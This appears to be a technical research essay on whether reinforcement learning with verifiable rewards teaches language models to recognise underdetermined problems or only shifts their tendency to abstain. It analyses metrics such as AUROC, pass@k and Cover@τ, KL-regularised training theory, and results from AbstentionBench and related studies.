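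The difficulty of the answerable problems can also distort the ranking. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench, a large collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, has no separate label for answerable questions that are too hard for the model. The model trained in that work abstains on these as well as on unanswerable questions. Even if such a model never looks for a missing premise, it will have a high AUROC when the answerable problems in the test are easy and a low one when they are very hard.

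Matched pairs reduce this problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for models that use tools. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and abstain in the other, and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly. A model that always abstains or always acts scores zero. One that abstains with probability p regardless of content succeeds on a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

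On this measure, Model A would score about 2% and Model B about 30%. But paired accuracy still depends on the threshold. In the invented figures for the short race before training, the model abstains on 4% of attempts at the incomplete version and 1% at the complete one, so it would score about 4%, less than a model that abstained by coin toss. It is therefore useful to check also whether the model is more likely to abstain on the incomplete version in each pair. In the "Before" column of the table, this is true of all three pairs, including the short race that lowered the overall AUROC.

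Small samples cause a subtler error. The common-shift argument applies to the true abstention probabilities, but a researcher sees only counts of abstentions. If every underdetermined problem had an abstention probability of 0.04 and every answerable one 0.01, the true AUROC would be 1. With 20 responses per problem, many problems of both kinds would have no abstentions, and the estimated AUROC would be about 0.70. After a common shift that multiplied the odds by 20, the estimate would rise to about 0.98. Training would only have made an existing difference easier to measure, but it would seem to have taught the model to distinguish the two kinds of problem.

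One remedy is to take many more samples from the untrained model. Another is to read a score directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) does this by computing a margin between answering and abstaining after the model has read the question. The sign of the margin matched the model's eventual behaviour in 97.6% of cases on average. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, although an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones fell on the answering side. This method is less suitable for a model that reasons at length, because the model's decision may depend on what it writes while reasoning.

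AUROC can also rise because a model has learned a superficial cue, such as a puzzle having few premises. A test can expose this by including short complete puzzles and long incomplete ones. If a model's internal signal of a missing premise never affects its output, AUROC computed from abstentions will be 0.5, so only measuring its hidden states could reveal the signal.

### Stricter versions of pass@k

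Yue and colleagues acknowledge that pass@k becomes meaningless when k is large enough, because even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. They respond that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, far too few for random words to work. This is a good answer for long mathematical solutions, but abstention does not need an astronomical number of attempts. Model A has an even chance of abstaining at least once in 35 attempts, and a 99% chance in 228.

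The score also depends on how researchers draw the samples. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely words more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely words once the others account for 95% of the probability. If a model's decision to abstain depended on one word with a probability of 2%, against a single alternative, a temperature of 0.6 would reduce that probability to about 0.15% and pass@256 from 99.4% to 32%. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove the word, so pass@256 would be zero. A model that reasons before answering spreads the decision over many words, so the effect would be less extreme, but comparing two models still requires the same settings for both.

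Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to read electronic health records. In one task, the model had to decide whether a patient was eligible for a clinical trial, excluded from it, or irrelevant to it. Random guessing among three labels gives a pass@12 of over 99%, so they introduced a stricter measure, Reliable Pass@k. It requires the correct label to appear at least ⌈k/C⌉ + 2 times in k attempts, where C is the number of possible labels and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The entropy of the answers, which measures how widely they are spread over the labels, must also be below 0.8 log C.

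With 12 attempts and three labels, Reliable Pass@k requires the correct label to appear at least six times. A random guesser would meet this requirement on about 18% of problems, and the entropy condition lowers its success rate to below 3%. The metric therefore filters out most random guessing, but not a fixed preference for one label. Lin and colleagues found that the untrained Llama-3-3B passed on 42% of the "excluded" cases, 3% of the "irrelevant" ones and none of the "eligible" ones. They took this to indicate where the model lacked competence, but a model that often answered "excluded" regardless of the record could produce a similar pattern.

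This weakness is decisive for abstention because a model that always abstains would pass every underdetermined problem, while Model B, which does distinguish them from determined problems, would usually fail. With 256 attempts per problem and the options "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined", Model B would need 88 abstentions to pass but would average about 77, so it would pass only about 7% of underdetermined problems.

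Lin and colleagues also use pass@k to predict how much reinforcement learning will improve a model, a purpose that suits it better. Across seven kinds of medical calculation, the untrained model's pass@12, in the stricter form where there were few labels, closely predicted the improvement (R² = 0.91). Likewise, Model A's high pass@256 means that training on underdetermined problems would have some abstentions to reinforce, but it does not show whether the model would learn to abstain on the right problems.

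Cover@τ replaces the question of whether a model ever succeeds with the question of how often it does. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define it as the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the responses are correct. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ.

The weights explain Model A's score. Values of τ below t carry a fraction 1 − (1 − t)ᵏ of the total weight. At k = 256, values below 0.02 carry 99.4% of the weight, so pass@256 mostly measures whether a model's success rates exceed very low thresholds.

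Dragoi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions trained by reinforcement learning on five types of mathematics problem, using test problems unlike those in training. The starting model answered correctly at least 20% of the time on 14.9% of the problems, but at least 80% of the time on only 1.1%. For a version trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Cover@τ therefore shows a difference in reliability that pass@k can hide when k is large.

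On underdetermined problems, Cover@0.2 would be 0% for Model A and 100% for Model B, which correctly ranks Model B above Model A. But after the common shift, Model A would abstain on 29% of attempts at every problem, so its Cover@0.2 would also be 100%. A model that always abstains would score 100% at every τ. Like Reliable Pass@k, Cover@τ removes credit for rare lucky successes, but it cannot detect indiscriminate abstention unless researchers also measure false abstentions.

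### Asking for the missing premise

Another repair is a reason-checked measure, which credits an abstention only if the model also identifies what is missing, much as CoT-Pass@K requires valid reasoning behind a correct answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines a positive number x by cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y. The problem never defines y, so a model that replies "I don't know" but asks for some other detail has abstained for the wrong reason.

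This makes pass@k more informative because the right explanation is usually harder to guess than the phrase. Suppose the long race has one link missing and Model A, whenever it abstains, names one of the 199 possible links at random. Its chance of earning credit on one attempt falls from 2% to about 0.01%, and its pass@256 falls from 99.4% to about 2.5%. A base model that scored high on this stricter measure would probably have some way of finding what is missing, and training that made it do so more often could reasonably count as sharpening.

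The benefit is smaller for short problems. The four-runner race has only three links between neighbouring runners, so a model that named one at random when it abstained would still have a pass@256 of about 82%. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the starting number is the only thing that could plausibly be missing. Problems with many plausible gaps are therefore the best tests.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* asks for explanations partly because a model might produce "I don't know" at random. Five reasoning models abstained on 16.9% to 54.2% of mathematics problems altered to be unanswerable, and gave a correct explanation on 14.4% to 48.2%. For each model, at least 85% of abstentions came with a correct explanation, which suggests that few were random. However, the prompt explicitly offered the option to abstain, and some alterations made problems contradictory or unrealistic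 without removing information.

In the same tests, one method of cutting reasoning short raised the abstention rate of R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 16.9% to 35.9%, but the rate of correct explanations rose only from 14.4% to 27.8%, so the share of abstentions with a correct explanation fell from about 85% to 77%. The model's accuracy on answerable problems also fell, from 62.0% to 55.3%, a drop that could include new false abstentions.

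False abstentions must still be counted even when a judge checks the model's reasons. A model could abstain on every race puzzle and explain that the puzzle does not specify how the two runners in the question compare. A lenient judge might accept that explanation for the incomplete race, but it would be wrong for the complete race, where the comparison follows from the chain of premises even though no single premise states it. Only the model's response to the complete puzzle would show that it has learned a formula. Gu and colleagues score the detection of missing conditions separately from abstention, but their instructions to the detection judge take it as given that information is missing, so this score cannot show false detections on answerable questions.

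A stricter check could require a counterexample, as the fairground game does. A program could verify the finishing order the model supplied. The complete race has no counterexample, so a false abstention could never earn credit. But it would still leave the user without an answer, and a score based only on underdetermined problems would not reflect that. Liang and colleagues measure false abstentions separately, as the share of answerable questions on which the model says "I don't know", and they subtract a point from the reward for each one in training. That share has to be measured on single attempts, because over 256 attempts even Model B abstains at least once on most answerable problems.

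## What a reward can and cannot change, in theory

In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the probability of each response after training is exactly the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Training therefore only reweights responses that the base model could already give, which seems to support the disposition reading. But it can also separate problems that the base model treated identically, because the reward depends on the correct label of each training problem.

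### The optimum of regularised training

Suppose a base model gives response y to a certain problem with probability π₀(y), and the response earns a reward r(y). Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that earn a high average reward without departing too far from the base model. The standard objective is to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π[r(y)] is the average reward under the new probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures the departure from the base model. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, RLVR and training on human preferences share this objective and differ only in the source of the reward.

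*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the optimum by combining the two terms into one logarithm:

β Σ π(y) log( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The numerators π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible result of training.

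The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model research largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

With a reward of 1 for correct responses and 0 for all others, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of a correct response, c/(1 − c), by exp(1/β), where c is the base model's total probability of responding correctly. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) shows that every correct response becomes more probable by the same factor, so the proportions among different correct solutions do not change. A response with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. The chance of success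 never falls on any problem, so pass@k cannot fall for any k.

Real training does not match this ideal. Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with prolonged RLVR, with the model it started from, on mathematics, code, logic and factual questions. With up to 8,192 attempts per question, the trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model had failed, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. The formula ignores the effect of updates on other questions, which probably caused many of the losses.

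### Separating the training problems

The hypothetical Model A abstains with probability 0.02 on every problem. Suppose a developer trains it on labelled problems and gives it a reward of 1 for abstaining on the underdetermined ones and for answering the others correctly. If β is 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000.

On an underdetermined problem, the probability of abstaining rises from about 2% to 99.8%. On an answerable problem that the model gets right 60% of the time, almost all of the probability moves to the correct answer, and the probability of abstaining falls from 2% to about 1.5 in a million. AUROC on the training problems therefore rises from 0.5 to 1.

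Before training, Model A behaved the same way on all of these problems. The distinction came from the developer's labels, through the reward, and a lookup table of those labels would produce the same result. The odds of abstaining rise 22,000-fold on underdetermined problems and fall more than 13,000-fold on the answerable one, so training did not shift them in the same direction on every problem.

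The claim that reinforcement learning only reweights responses is compatible with abstention being either a capability or a disposition. Model A could already write "cannot be determined", so training has added no new response. But if the trained model also abstains on the right unseen problems, it makes a distinction that it did not make before training.

The formula does not predict behaviour on unseen problems, because they earn no reward during training. If the network has memorised the labels, its abstention rate on new problems will still be about 2%. If it has become more likely to abstain in general, the rate will rise equally on complete and incomplete problems. The two rates will differ only if it has learned to use some sign of a missing premise, even a superficial one. Testing for recognition therefore requires unseen problems, preferably ones where superficial signs are misleading.

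Theorems about generalisation have to assume something about what the network already represents. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer. The earlier layers supply fixed features, numerical descriptions of the prompt and the response so far. The main assumption is that a single setting of the final layer would score the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ on all prompts.

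For the race puzzles, this assumption means that the features must already differ between the complete version and the shortened one. If the features were identical, any final layer would give "yes" the same score on both puzzles, and likewise "cannot be determined", so it could not prefer the right response to each. The theorem covers a model that has the relevant information but does not yet use it in its answers. In practice, training could also create the information, because RLVR usually changes the earlier layers too, but the theorem does not cover that case.

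### What the support and sharpening theorems assume

A model's support is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues explain that the final step of a language model gives every token some probability, so the support includes every finite response that the generation rules permit. The claim that training cannot leave the base model's support therefore rules out almost nothing if taken literally. In practice, what matters is how small the probability is. Even after 8,192 failed attempts at a problem, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.04%.

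Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define support by how much better the base model is than random guessing. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a version of the basic policy-gradient algorithm can raise that probability to 1 − ε with roughly (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 1/α term is 50 when α is 0.02 and 1,000 when α is 0.001.

Training is much harder when the base model is hardly better than random. A random guess at a response of N tokens, with k options for each, is right with probability 1/kᴺ. With ten options and 20 tokens, that is one chance in 10²⁰. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that training with rewards for the final response may then need a number of checks that grows exponentially with N. Checking each token as the model writes it avoids this growth. In their experiment, responses that started with a probability near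 zero stayed there when only the complete response earned a reward, but became more probable when each token was checked.

These results assume that every prompt has exactly one correct response, of a fixed length, and the barrier is a worst-case result. They suggest that reinforcement learning can easily teach a model to write "cannot be determined", since the phrase is short and Model A already writes it in 2% of attempts. Teaching a model to carry out a long search for a second situation that fits the premises could be much harder. If a base model almost never carries out such a search, a reward for the final answer may never reinforce it, even though the same reward easily makes the phrase more common.

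Some theorems use "sharpening" in a narrower sense than it has here. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define it as shifting a model towards responses that score highly on a measure of the model's own certainty, with no outside labels. Their main example is the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model. Using this measure as the reward in the formula raises every base probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

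Suppose Model A answers "yes" to the shortened race puzzle with probability 0.98 and abstains with probability 0.02. With β = 1, sharpening in this sense squares both probabilities, and the chance of abstaining falls from 0.02 to about 0.0004. The labelled reward raises that chance instead, because it can favour a rare response over a common one.

Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for this kind of sharpening must grow at least in proportion to the average of 1/π₀(y*), where y* is the base model's most probable response to a prompt, though not necessarily the correct one. This lower bound applies to methods that can only sample responses from the base model and read off their probabilities. Methods that deliberately explore unusual responses can avoid it if the set of possible models has enough structure.

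*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related method, which rewards a response for agreeing with the majority of the model's own samples. It proves that training converges on the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and every update makes that answer more probable. Under these conditions, Model A would stop abstaining on the shortened puzzle.

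He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using another label-free reward, this time for confident responses. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three of them. This is good evidence that label-free rewards mostly amplify what a model already prefers. The calculation for Model A shows that RLVR with correct labels does not have the same limit, at least on the training problems.

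### Abstentions too rare to reinforce

The formula for the optimum assumes that training accounts for every possible response, however improbable. If a base model abstains with probability 0.001 on an underdetermined problem, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 abstains about 96% of the time. But in practice the model learns only from the responses it samples, and it may never sample an abstention.

If a model abstains with probability p, a group of eight samples on one problem has a 1 − (1 − p)⁸ chance of containing at least one abstention. This is 0.8% for p = 0.001 and about 15% for p = 0.02. One pass through 1,000 underdetermined problems would produce about eight groups with an abstention to reinforce at the lower rate, and about 149 at the higher one. A single problem would need 87 groups to have an even chance of at least one abstention at the lower rate, and five at the higher one.

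If none of the eight responses to an underdetermined problem abstains, all of them earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them about that problem. Training on answerable problems discourages abstention, because an abstention in a group of mostly correct answers earns less than the group's average. The same network handles both kinds of problem, so abstention could also become rarer on underdetermined problems before the model has sampled enough correct abstentions there to counteract this effect.

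A model that could learn the distinction may therefore fail to learn abstention in a training run because it had almost no examples to learn from. To rule this out, a researcher can report how many groups contained an abstention, or raise the initial abstention rate with a prompt that mentions the option.

### Blanket policies

Training can also increase the reward without improving recognition. Let u be the share of underdetermined problems in the training set and a the model's accuracy when it answers the others. A model that always abstains earns an average reward of u, and one that always answers earns (1 − u)a. The table gives the average rewards when a is 60%.

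| Share of underdetermined problems | Always abstain | Always answer | Abstain on exactly the underdetermined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Always answering earns more than always abstaining when 20% of the problems are underdetermined, and less when 50% are. The two policies earn the same when the underdetermined share, u, equals a/(1 + a), which is 37.5% for this model. Perfect recognition earns the most whether the share is 20% or 50%, but training may change a model's general readiness to abstain much more easily than it teaches the model to check for missing premises.

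Until Model A learns some such distinction, a blanket policy is the best it can do. If it abstains with probability p on every problem, its average reward is pu + (1 − p)(1 − u)a. This is linear in p, so the maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. With the half-and-half mix, training could raise the hit rate from 2% to 100% while discrimination stayed at chance.

A model that always abstains can also get stuck. All eight responses earn 1 on each underdetermined problem and 0 on each answerable one, so group-based training has no differences in reward to learn from. To start learning again, the model would have to sample a correct answer to an answerable problem, which becomes rare for the same reason that abstentions can be rare at the start.

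The same arithmetic applies to a model that has some evidence about missing premises. If it assigns probability q to a problem being underdetermined, abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)a, so abstaining is better once q exceeds a/(1 + a). This threshold is 37.5% for problems that the model would get right 60% of the time if they were answerable, and about 9% for very hard problems, where its accuracy would be 10%.

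Such a reward therefore encourages a model to answer "cannot be determined" on hard problems that it rates as probably answerable. The model loses little reward by doing so, since it would seldom have found the answer. This behaviour looks like a failure to recognise which problems are underdetermined, but a model that estimates q accurately and maximises its reward can also produce it.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

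Many tests contain no problem for which abstention is the correct answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, because a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

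Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used this kind of scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses on a scale and may give partial credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers encourage models to guess when they optimise them for tests that give no credit for abstaining. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

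The argument is about the incentive to abstain, not the ability to recognise when abstention is appropriate. Even a model that could identify every missing premise would do best to guess if abstaining never earned a point. A model that rarely abstains after training on such rewards may therefore still be able to recognise underdetermined problems. The argument does not apply where the answer key lists "cannot be determined" as correct, because abstaining then earns a point like any other correct answer.

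Such rewards affect training less directly than the argument about test scores suggests. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so the formula for the optimum reduces their probabilities by the same factor. If a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 38% of the time and abstains 2% of the time, wrong answers remain 19 times as common as abstentions after training. The ideal update therefore does not replace abstentions with wrong answers on the training problems.

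Any increase in guessing elsewhere must come from generalisation. Ravikumar argues that a model rewarded only for definite answers learns to give them in general, even to questions it should decline. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers so that abstaining is worthwhile when the model's confidence is below a stated threshold. The penalty changes the incentive, but the model still needs a reliable estimate of its chance of being right.

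### A theorem about "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. OpenAI's summary of their work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

Bastounis and colleagues (2024) reach a related conclusion from the theory of computation. According to Ravikumar, their theorem concerns systems that reason consistently, meaning that if they solve a task, they also solve every paraphrase of it in a family that a computer program could list. If such a system always answers, it must give wrong answers infinitely often on certain classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. A consistent system that never answers incorrectly must compute an "I don't know" function, at least implicitly. That function needs a parameter for when to give up, because no boundary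 fixed in advance is enough.

Ravikumar does not apply the theorem directly to current language models, because they lack the consistency it assumes. RLVR rewards a model for its answers to particular prompts, which does not in general make it consistent across all paraphrases. Common methods of abstention, such as declining whenever a confidence score is low, also do not necessarily compute the function in the theorem. A guarantee of infinitely many errors over an infinite set of problems does not imply any particular error rate on a finite test.

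## Abstention before and after reasoning training

The formula for the ideal update does not predict how readily a model will abstain on problems outside its training set, so researchers have compared models before and after training that gave no credit for abstaining.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, ask for an opinion or leave the user's intention unclear. The questions closest to underdetermined problems lack necessary context. The researchers created some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, which could leave only "How many bolts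 in total does it take?"

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified each response as an abstention or not. Clarifying questions and clear expressions of uncertainty counted as abstentions, as did "I don't know". Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a test sample. The main measure is recall, or hit rate.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models. Average abstention recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, a reasoning model built from it. It was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.43 for its reasoning counterpart, s1.1. The 24% is therefore the average of drops of 20 and 28 percentage points, or 30% and 39% relative to the starting rates.

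Neither pair isolates reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating reasoning generated by the full DeepSeek R1, and s1.1 also learned from written examples. For s1.1, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after the reasoning, which could discourage abstention. OpenAI's o1 did go through reinforcement learning. Its recall was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such reasoning training.

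Longer reasoning did not help s1.1 abstain. As its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention recall stayed flat on the stripped grade-school problems and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. The results for o1 were mixed. On stripped science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

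Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. It was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so false abstentions were rare. However, when precision is this high, small differences in it can have a large effect on d′. Suppose that a test has equal numbers of questions that do and don't warrant abstention, and that 98% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's abstentions are appropriate. With a hit rate of 0.71, its false-abstention rate is 1.4% and its d′ is about 2.7. If s1.1 has the same precision with a hit rate of 0.43, its false-abstention rate is 0.9% and its d′ is about 2.2, so it discriminates less well than Qwen. If s1.1's precision is instead 99.6%, its d′ is also about 2.7, and the two models differ only in their threshold for abstaining.

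A judge that misclassifies about one response in eight cannot reliably detect such a small difference in precision. The judge's prompt also included the ground-truth label for each question, with a warning that the label could be wrong. A label marking a question as answerable may have made the judge less likely to count a response as an abstention, which would raise the measured precision.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. They used questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench and warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing. They then subtracted the rate of correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from the rate of correct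 answers on answerable ones. The difference was higher for the reasoning models than for the instruction-tuned models, which on the whole abstained correctly at a higher rate than they answered correctly.

The result shows that the pattern extends beyond two pairs and persists when the prompt allows abstention. But a higher threshold for abstaining would produce the same result. A model that abstains less readily will correctly abstain on fewer unanswerable questions. It will also attempt some answerable questions it would otherwise have declined, and get some of them right. Both changes widen the gap between performance on answerable and unanswerable questions, as does any improvement in solving problems.

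All the reasoning models also abstained less accurately than the 83 people whose responses Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed. The comparison favours the people, because they had to classify each question as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable" before they wrote anything. The prompt told the models to watch for questions without a definitive answer, but they had to point these out themselves in a free response.

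### Results by training stage

AbstentionBench comes closest to isolating the effect of RLVR when it tests Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied supervised fine-tuning. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives average recall and accuracy across the datasets.

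| Stage | 8B: recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

RLVR lowered recall by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger, far less than the drops in the two reasoning pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a degradation, but it is weak evidence that RLVR causes large losses. The RLVR stage also raised accuracy by no more than a point, so it may have been too mild to show the effect of heavier reasoning training.

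On questions with missing context, which matter most here, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The averages don't show this drop. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. The data did contain the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench includes other questions from the same collection, so training on CoCoNot may have inflated some of the later scores.

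The table also gives rare measurements of true base models, which abstained on 44% and 49% of the questions that called for it. These averages cover all the kinds of question in the benchmark, and the judge accepted many forms of hedging, so they do not show that a base model often writes "cannot be determined" when a logic puzzle lacks a premise. If base models do abstain this often on underdetermined problems, RLVR will have plenty of abstentions to reinforce.

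### Refusal after standard reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used reinforcement learning to train two base models and two instruction-tuned models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They built a dataset, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), to test the effect on abstention.

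OpenAI's o3-mini made the SUM problems by altering problems from the same competition collection. For each problem, the model chose the most suitable of five changes: deleting a key fact, making a key fact vague, adding an unrealistic condition, referring to something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. It could also decline to make any change. SUM therefore includes contradictory and incomplete questions as well as underdetermined ones.

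One original problem says that consecutive positive integers starting with 1 are on a blackboard, and that after someone erases one of them, the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem is underdetermined, because the erased number could be 37 from the 18 integers 27 to 44, or 21 from the 35 integers 18 to 52. A model that had gone through standard reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. Its calculation was correct, but it never tried a different number of integers.

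Checking such problems takes mathematical expertise, so two of the researchers reviewed 300 samples. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's alterations valid, compared with 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.519, so even experts often disagreed about whether an altered competition problem was a valid unanswerable one. The test set is more reliable than the training data because people verified all 246 of its problems.

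Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. At the start of training, the four models' average refusal rates across the three sets were between 0 and about 20%, and all four then fell. On UMWP, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 30% to 8%. The next table gives the rates after training.

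| Model after standard reinforcement learning | SUM | UMWP | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (started as a base model) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (started as a base model) | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 8% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 1% |

This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning without credit for abstention can make models abstain less, because it compares the same models before and after training. The effect may have been strengthened by an instruction that Shi and colleagues added to every question, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Standard training never rewarded this reply, whereas ordinary RLVR often does not mention the option.

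The scoring was also much stricter than in AbstentionBench. A response counted as a refusal only if its final answer was "I don't know", so a model got no credit if it asked for the missing number or expressed its answer in terms of that number. For the answerable test sets, Shi and colleagues report accuracy but not false abstentions. Their results therefore cannot show whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became worse at telling underdetermined problems from answerable ones or only became less likely to abstain on both.

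### Penalties stated in the prompt

If training has only raised a model's threshold for abstaining, a strong enough incentive in the prompt might lower it again. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 models that were at or near the frontier in 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The prompt instructed the model to maximise its expected score, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control prompt also allowed "I don't know" but didn't mention points.

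With a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability p scores an average of p − λ(1 − p) points by answering. This is positive only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so a model should answer if it is more than 50% confident at a penalty of 1, but only if it is more than 99% confident at a penalty of 100.

These thresholds had little effect on when the models abstained. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty, and the rate of wrong answers hardly changed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although the models were wrong on 6% to 36% of the questions. Even the most accurate model would have averaged about −5 points per question at a penalty of 100, compared with 0 for always abstaining. But zero abstentions in about 70,000 responses is surprising enough that a scoring fault should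 be ruled out.

The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that were much harder for the models. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of them with the control prompt and 20.76% at a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. Prompts can therefore change how often some models abstain, at least on difficult questions.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the lack of abstention is "an ingrained behavior" rather than a missing capability, because the models can follow the format, discuss the penalties and occasionally abstain. They also write that the models lack the ability to gauge uncertainty. These claims are consistent only if "capability" means being able to produce an abstention, which even the hypothetical Model A can do. If it means being able to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, the second claim implies that the capability is missing.

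Abstention rates that do not respond to penalties cannot show whether a model lacks the ability to recognise its uncertainty or the disposition to act on it. A model that puts its chance of being right at 70% and still answers at a penalty of 100 has an ingrained habit of answering. A model that puts every answer at 99.9% also never abstains, but it is following the instructions correctly and its estimates of its own accuracy are useless. Researchers could help to separate these explanations in the GPQA results by checking how often GPT-4o, under the control prompt, had correctly answered the questions it later declined. Its accuracy on those questions would be lower than on the rest if it declined them because it recognised its own uncertainty, and the same if it declined at random.

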